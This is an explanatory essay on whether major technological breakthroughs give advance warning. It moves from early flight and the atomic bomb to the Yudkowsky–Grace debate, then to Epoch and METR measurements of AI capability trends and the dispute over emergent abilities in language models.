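His pessimism did not last. That autumn the brothers tested about 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and found that the published figures they had relied on were misleading. Their 1902 glider flew well and they could steer it. They then needed mainly an engine and propellers. So they had good reason to expect success more than a year before their first powered flights on December 17, 1903, the longest of which covered 852 feet.

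The public was following a different project, led by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. He had flown an unmanned steam-powered model more than half a mile in 1896, and the War Department had given him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a person. That version crashed into the Potomac on October 7, 1903. Two days later the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a working flying machine, but the Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared.

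Simon Newcomb, one of America's best-known astronomers, published a more careful argument that same month. If an aircraft doubles in every dimension, it has four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so large machines are at a disadvantage. He joked that the first successful flyer would come from a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. The scaling argument is correct, but it does not determine how large a machine could fly with the engines of 1903, and Newcomb guessed far too low.

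Many people doubted that the Wright brothers had flown, even years after their first flight. In January 1906, three months after Wilbur's 24-mile flight, *Scientific American* questioned the reports, partly because American newspapers had not covered such remarkable flights. The brothers had hidden their first flight less thoroughly than the American government later hid the atomic bomb, but they had since stopped flying to protect their invention while they looked for a buyer. Most doubts ended only in August 1908, almost five years after the first flight, when Wilbur flew in front of crowds in France.

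### Patterns in the warnings

AI Impacts researchers have commented on several cases, but they have not published a systematic count of how many years ahead governments expected each jump. Nuclear weapons came from what Grace calls "late understanding". According to AI Impacts, even physicists did not generally think they were possible a few years before their use. Grace (2015) argues that the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realized it could, which suggests that they were already worth building when people discovered they were possible.

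This helps explain why the warning was short. If an idea becomes practical gradually, small and expensive attempts can give people decades of warning. If it is already worth a huge investment when somebody thinks of it, the warning may last only as long as the construction. Grace's account is a little too simple, however, because the American government did very little for two of its six years of warning. Roosevelt's first uranium committee began with $6,000, and he approved a much larger effort only in October 1941, after British findings had reached him.

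Theory was useful for predicting some breakthroughs but misleading about others. Nuclear physics suggested that an atomic bomb was possible, but physicists' understanding of superconductivity seemed to rule out the materials that soon broke the record for the highest superconducting temperature. Trends in rocketry alone would have been enough to predict the first intercontinental missiles.

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, found that the first version of a technology was nearly always bad in the cases AI Impacts had studied. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first equipment for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. This pattern should make warnings longer, because a poor first version shows everyone that the technology is possible before it matters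 much. The atomic bomb is Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before the first test. As a result, there was no weak public prototype that might have warned everyone else.

Even a prototype may give little warning, because progress often speeds up after a major advance. The first laser did not make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication, but laser eye surgery was performed successfully within 18 months.

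Experts also tended to disagree right up to the event. The team behind the first transatlantic telegraph cable argued about how signals travel through very long cables, and misunderstanding this led to the cable's failure. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin's properties delayed its development by about ten years. According to Korzekwa, however, these communities mostly agreed on the outline of the problem and "knew what they didn't know". If that is right, expert disagreement is weak evidence that an advance is far away, and what the experts disagree about is more informative.

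Korzekwa presented these patterns as impressions and put the chance that at least one was mostly wrong at about 50%. The cases share the AI Impacts collection's bias toward abrupt advances. Computers, guns and cell phones also changed the world, but none has such a distinct first moment. The patterns may therefore hold only for breakthroughs with an obvious date.

### Yudkowsky's case against waiting for an alarm

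In 2017 some researchers thought it was too early to work on making artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, safe. Yudkowsky (2017) replied in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they were implicitly waiting for a signal that would never come.

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people are afraid of looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so no one is embarrassed to go.

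He then argues that researchers will not get a comparable signal for AGI. Wilbur Wright's estimate of fifty years and Fermi's doubts in 1939 show that even people about to succeed can think success is remote. Before a breakthrough, researchers usually think "I don't see how to do this", and that feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. People outside the leading project have even less to go on, because the timing depends on what the best-informed group knows, not on average knowledge in the field.

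Researchers also can't judge how close a breakthrough is by how difficult their work feels, because tools keep improving. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks had only just managed five years earlier. But researchers at the frontier always work on whatever is still hard, so their work never starts to feel easy.

He also doubted that confident long-range predictions came from any real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists answered, and one of them named a score of 80% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Programs scored 50 to 60% at the time, and within months a new method reached up to 70%, still below the panelist's figure. He also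 cited a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median answer was 44 years. Others were asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their median answer was 121 years. A reader pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later.

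People will dispute the significance of any milestone short of AGI. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned as much about how well special-purpose methods work for chess as about progress toward general intelligence. Yudkowsky expected skeptics to keep pointing to whatever AI still could not do, such as holding a sensible conversation. Chatbots can now do that, but the argument continues. He concluded that people should act before they are certain, or expect to act too late.

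### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) answered in *Beyond fire alarms* that there are hardly any fire alarms of this kind, even for fires. In one filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace thinks real alarms help by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, and giving a cautious person something to point to besides their own fear. In schools and other large institutions, they also signal that someone in authority expects everyone to leave.

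She agrees that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond, but thinks they do respond as evidence builds up and a few people risk looking silly. Biologists restricted some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s after a small group raised concerns, and other scientists objected until the end. Several countries banned ozone-depleting chemicals after a 1976 scientific report, which followed years of work by worried researchers. She knows of no single moment in either case that made concern respectable. She advises people to correct for the bias toward calm and keep reading the evidence, since the lack of an alarm is no reason to act on a danger they would otherwise think unlikely.

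Of the events on her list, Hiroshima comes closest to a true alarm, because the whole world learned of the danger at once. Even so, Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. She admits that surrendering may be a poor equivalent of leaving a burning building.

### Both arguments against the record

The nuclear case strongly supports Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge. By 1945 a physicist outside the Manhattan Project could know all the published science and still be wrong by years about when the bomb would be ready. Flight supports it too, since the Wrights knew by late 1902 what newspaper editors still did not know a year later. The problem is likely to recur wherever the leading group has reasons to withhold its results, as companies with unreleased AI models may.

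Yudkowsky's claim that even insiders can't tell when a breakthrough is close is weaker. Wilbur Wright made his remark at a low point, and within about a year he had good evidence against it. Yudkowsky describes Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but that left a 10% chance of something that could lead to a bomb, which was also a warning. By Szilard's account, Fermi called the possibility "remote", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if it could kill you.

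A reader of Yudkowsky's essay used a die to explain why the last forecast before a breakthrough often looks foolish. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is always 20 years, and a forecaster who says "twenty years" the year before it happens has made no mistake. But that forecaster should also say that the chance within five years is about 23%, which may be enough reason to prepare.

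Expert pessimism can still be some evidence that a breakthrough is distant. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a breakthrough is less than five years away. If experts say "decades away" 90% of the time when it is distant and 60% of the time when it is near, their saying so lowers the chance to about 14%. Nobody has measured these percentages for real technologies. Yudkowsky chose two famous predictions that were wrong, and a fair test would also count the cases where experts said "decades" and were right.

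Grace's account fits how governments behaved. Britain and the United States committed to building an atomic bomb while experts still disagreed and before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, though no public signal had made the decision socially acceptable. But slow acceptance of the idea used up much of the warning time. Such a delay can do harm even though other dangers also lack a public signal, particularly when a technology might leave only a year or two to respond.

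Grace also points out that people build fire alarms, deciding beforehand what should set them off and what everyone should then do. They can make these rules without looking frightened, because there is no fire yet. Britain did something similar after Frisch and Peierls sent in their calculation. In April 1940 it asked a small group of physicists, later known as the MAUD Committee, to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible, which made taking the idea seriously part of their work. In July 1941 they reported that it was, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. That estimate was about a year and a half too early, but their report did more than Einstein's letter to get the American project moving.

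## Has AI progress followed a steady trend?

On the broadest measures available, AI has improved steadily for years at a time, but the pace roughly doubled in late 2024. Older AI records also look fairly smooth. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no such jump from AlexNet, a neural network whose win in a 2012 image-labeling contest persuaded much of the field to switch to such networks. The contest's winners mislabeled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, while AlexNet mislabeled 16.4%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 percentage points a year, AlexNet was about three years ahead of trend, although two contests are weak evidence of a trend.

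Unlike chess programs and image labelers, language models do many tasks, so tracking their progress takes a scale that covers many of them. Researchers mostly use two such scales, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers give to AI models. A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because the best models soon score near 100% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a solution from educational testing, which has to compare students who took different exams. It gives every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A model's expected score is then:

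expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems in machine learning, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but very different slopes:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
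| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A gain of 13 points would therefore take a model from failing most of the ARC-AGI puzzles to solving most of them. On WeirdML, the same gain would raise a score of 20% to just over 40%. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI could easily mistake steady progress for a sudden jump.

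Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' test results. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so a steady trend in the index comes from those results and isn't assumed by the method.

The index's scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores have meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. New test results can shift the scores of old models, so comparing scores from two versions of the index is risky. Developers can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes its score too high.

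### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's measure has a more natural unit. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model itself works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files was a certain kind of program, took people a few seconds. One of the harder ones, making a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times as fast, took eight hours.

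The researchers first paid skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and collected more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They then had each AI model try each task about eight times and fitted this curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task. This is close to METR's finding that the tasks models completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than their time horizon. A model with a horizon of several hours could therefore still be unreliable on one-hour tasks.

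Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain, and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the error ranges of the old ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes doubling times from this version of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for the period since 2023. Over two years, the horizon grows about 13-fold at the slower rate and almost 48-fold at the faster one.

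### The change of rate in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress changed around that time on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index of results on WeirdML.

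Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a single straight line, another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever point best fit the data. The other five were smooth curves that kept accelerating, the steepest of which was a hyperbola. As in the tests of Moore's and Wright's laws, Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted them to the early data, measured how far off they were over the next six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process.

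On three of the four metrics, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the older line and then improved about two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth metric, WeirdML. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

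In a later analysis, with scores as of September 1, 2026, Epoch AI put the two slopes at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Extending the older line shows how far the record moved away from it. (The lead in months is the lead in points divided by the older slope.)

| Release date | Record-setting model | ECI | Older line on that date | Lead over the older line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
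| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 months |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 months |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 22 months |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 35 months |

The first reasoning models were less than a year ahead of trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity. The steeper slope mattered much more than this initial lead, since a forecaster who kept using the older trend line would not have expected a score like Claude Fable 5's until the spring of 2029.

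The new trend was not obvious from the first model. Epoch AI's 90% range for the older trend reached 137.8 in mid-September 2024, so o1-mini was still inside it. Three months later, o1 was clearly outside it. Nobody could have used these charts at the time, because METR published its first time-horizon chart in March 2025 and Epoch AI introduced its index later that year. Both groups chose their metrics after the change, which is the weakness in smooth curves that Yudkowsky pointed out.

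It is also unclear whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. Several continuously accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Epoch AI had earlier acknowledged, when describing the work behind the index, that its method for detecting accelerations assumed a single break, although a real acceleration might be more continuous. Both descriptions fit the data since 2024, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

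The label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning, used more computing power per answer, and had the models write out their reasoning. These changes help most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The three metrics that sped up draw heavily on those two subjects, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

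### Whether the faster trend has held

The trend line in the September analysis forecasts scores for later models, rising from 165.3 at the beginning of September 2026 to 166.4 at the beginning of October. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared around then. Lee used a slightly different version of the index, in which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 instead of 161.1. Subtracting that difference puts GPT-6 Astra at about 165, close to the line.

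Claude Fable 5 set its record on June 9, and no model released by mid-August beat it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By then the record was two points below the trend line, or about seven weeks behind, and progress might have seemed to be slowing. A few weeks later, GPT-6 Astra closed the gap in one step. Sood and colleagues found the same pattern of waits and steps in consumer technologies, but over much longer periods.

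By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top of the index. For a model released in mid-November, the September trend line predicts a score of about 168.2, with a 90% range from 164.6 to 174.3. The range is wide because it covers both the uncertainty in each model's score and the usual scatter of new records around the trend. A score of 174 would be about five months ahead of the line but still inside the range, so a single release would have to be more than five months early before anyone could confidently call it a departure from the trend.

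METR's original trend was too slow. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, a doubling every 207 days gives a time horizon of just under five hours by February 2026. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at about 12 hours. The old trend would not have reached 12 hours until about nine months later. Since o3 was already above the long-run line, a forecast that started from the line would have been even further off.

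METR's measurements have become much less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, going from the lower value to the upper would take almost 16 months. The tasks had become too easy for the models. Only 19 of them would take people longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time.

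Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time, because METR has to know how long people take to complete them. METR typically collected about four attempts per task. At that rate, ten 100-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of expert work, more than all the timed attempts in the 2025 paper combined.

METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the full title of their update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The pace may have risen again at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's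 estimate of the increase, based on scores on Anthropic's own index, though METR was unsure of the cause.

Computing power is one reason to doubt that any of these trends will continue indefinitely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and growth in computing power for the rest. If so, the trend would slow when companies could no longer expand their computing power so quickly. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes an alternative hypothesis to METR's exponential. METR's straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon fits very well, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the fit cannot rule out a later slowdown.

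### Does an equal step mean equal progress?

On METR's chart, every doubling of the time horizon counts as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship's shape and found that it was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was not much harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes.

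Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so the best models passed through this easier range in the following two years. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore come from the scale used to measure progress.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, and after rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks quite well, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. It is unknown whether difficulty will keep rising in the same way for tasks longer than about 30 hours, because METR's older tasks stop there.

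The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact, and for some tasks it has only an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounted for this uncertainty and included the failed attempts. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

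The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves because an error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change it. If METR has overestimated every human time by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon is too high by the same factor. Correcting the error would lower the whole line on the chart but leave its slope the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the predicted date for reaching a given horizon would be off by about five months at the post-2023 rate. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would also distort the slope. This could happen if METR recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks artificially short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

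Some critics make the more basic objection that ability has no natural scale. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Suppose four successive models, released a year apart, have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. The yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so progress is accelerating if measured in hours, but steady if measured in doublings. Neither unit is more correct, so whether AI progress is accelerating depends on the scale. The ECI has the same problem. Its points are equal steps in a statistical model of test scores, and Epoch AI itself warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to them.

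This objection weakens some claims about 2024 more than others. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so reasoning models were ahead in early 2025 on any scale. GPT-4.5, a large model without reasoning training, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. It is less certain that progress sped up afterward. Nearly all the reasoning models' records are above 137 points and nearly all the others are below it, so if points are easier to gain in the upper part of the scale, steady progress would look like an acceleration.

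A rough comparison of the two scales suggests that this is not the whole explanation. When Epoch AI introduced the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the time horizon would double every ten months at 6 points a year and every 130 days at 14 points a year. The second figure is close to METR's 131 days, but the match is looser than it looks, because METR's figure also covers 2023 and most of 2024, before the faster period began, and the two groups use some of the same kinds of tasks.

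### Benchmarks and ordinary work

A steady trend on benchmarks is a useful warning only if it helps predict how well models do the work people actually want done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on the ECI. A single score also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra led the index overall, but in software engineering it was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

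Models did poorly on METR's newer tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because a computer cannot easily check the result.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

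How much this gap matters for warning depends on whether it stays constant. If horizons in real work double as fast as those on METR's tasks, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 22 months. The trend would then still be a good guide to future capabilities, though not to current ones. If real-work horizons grow more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer. Naam thinks they are growing more slowly, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

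METR's 2025 results are more consistent with a constant gap. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. They also tested models on repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these repairs as the code's maintainers, and the models performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times. Part of the gap Naam found could therefore come from comparing AI with employees who know their work well. But Kwa and colleagues did not claim that their tasks represented a whole software job, and four months of data from one company are too little to establish a slower trend.

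### Two forecasts

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought that much more reinforcement learning might produce very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, he concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, according to METR's central estimate.

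Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made the opposite mistake. On January 14, 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of around five hours. She calculated that the long-run trend would raise this to a little under 20 hours, and added a few more in case the recent trend was faster.

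Seven weeks later she thought her forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. No model had yet reached 24 hours, but she no longer found it plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

Cotra's forecast was too low because she gave most of the weight to the longer record, whose slower growth rate no longer applied, and not because progress suddenly jumped. If she had started from the same five hours and used METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, she would have predicted about 42 hours. Her caution was reasonable, because the faster trend then rested on only a few years of data.

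Cotra also wondered whether the time horizon would still be a meaningful measure for such long tasks. A one-hour task, such as finding a bug, is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes a person months usually consists of many shorter tasks. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might handle software projects of almost any size, with some acting as managers and others doing the individual tasks. She thought this probably would not work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But to the extent that it worked, AI would go from two-week projects to year-long ones much sooner than one would expect from the doubling time.

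## Can an AI ability appear suddenly while average performance climbs steadily?

Yes, this can happen when a task requires many steps to all go right. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a mistake in any one ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰. That is 0.5% when p is 90%, 8% when p is 95%, and 61% when p is 99%. A rise of nine percentage points in reliability per step therefore takes the model from almost never completing the task to usually completing it.

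Longer tasks become feasible later:

| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | About 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | About 0% | 28% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 52% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 85% |

The last column shows the scores on a benchmark with equal numbers of all three tasks. The scores rise in every row, but the 500-step task stays practically impossible until the last row. This is a threshold crossing, like an aircraft gaining enough range to cross an ocean.

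Real tasks are usually more forgiving, because a model can notice a mistake and fix it. If a model had a one-hour time horizon and the same chance of a fatal error in every minute, it would complete only 6% of four-hour tasks. METR's success curve gives a higher figure, 20%, when β is 1, partly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Error correction can also cause a jump. A model that gets 10% of its steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten mistakes ends up with 99% of its steps right. Learning to check its work would therefore raise its success on the 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%, even if its first attempts at each step were no better.

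### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

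Experts can misread why a model fails. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training method was unsuitable and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later succeeded without such a change in design.

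Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. As a model's accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. The average number of wrong digits falls more gradually, from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

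"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can result from how answers are scored, using four sizes of GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps appeared when an answer counted only if every digit was right. When the same answers were scored by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With many more questions, the small models were slightly better than chance even under the strict scoring. A short test could easily miss this, since a model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of getting 100 questions in a row wrong.

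They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One rule required the model to match the right answer exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option as the most likely. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough metric.

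Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six tasks, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed flat. But they could not tell from this how large a model had to be before its score would rise. They also thought partial credit was an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer in which errors can accumulate.

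Later evidence on multiple-choice tests is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues made LaMDA's jumps disappear by using the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the same score on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark and still found that performance stayed flat until the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level, then improved.

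The scoring reply explains the arithmetic results well, and it gives forecasters something useful to track, because partial credit can reveal progress long before a model completes a task. But users often need the whole task done correctly, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong and one false step invalidates a proof. Such an ability can still arrive suddenly for the people it affects, even if a different metric shows steady progress.

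Even a good forecast of a smooth measure, such as reliability per step, may be too imprecise to predict success on a long task. If a forecaster expects 98% reliability per step and the model reaches 99%, its success rate on a 50-step task is 61% instead of the expected 36%. On a 500-step task, expecting 99.5% and getting 99.9% means 61% instead of 8%. Some jumps also have nothing to do with a model's size. Bengio and colleagues point out that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A chart of how larger models performed with the old prompts would have shown no sign of this improvement.

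### When the same training succeeds or fails by luck

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers a network starts training with and the random order of its training data. Charts of ability against model size usually plot one training run per size, so they cannot show how much a model's ability depends on the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The share in the successful group rose gradually with model size. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success at a certain size, and someone training one model per size would probably have seen that abrupt switch.

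For example, suppose the chance of learning an ability is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A company that trains one of each has a 20% chance of first seeing the ability in the small model, 40% in the medium one and 32% in the large one, and an 8% chance of not seeing it at all. Two companies using the same method could easily disagree about how large a model has to be to learn the ability.

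The split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not cause it. No model below a certain size learned to add longer numbers, but that size was well below the one at which most models learned to. The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. Training such a model from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they replaced the weights in its last layers with random numbers and continued its training, 80 times for each mixture of data. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, some runs never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, while others did at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large learned to give valid answers in every run.

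Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. They studied Pythia, a family of small language models with ten training runs for each size and copies saved throughout each run. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at very different times in different runs. Every run at the two largest sizes learned it, but some smaller models never did.

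The ability appeared when the model learned certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers took these patterns from a saved copy that had the ability and inserted them into the copy saved just before it, the earlier copy gained most of the missing performance. It therefore already had nearly everything else it needed. This means a model can be one component short of an ability even when its test scores show no sign of it.

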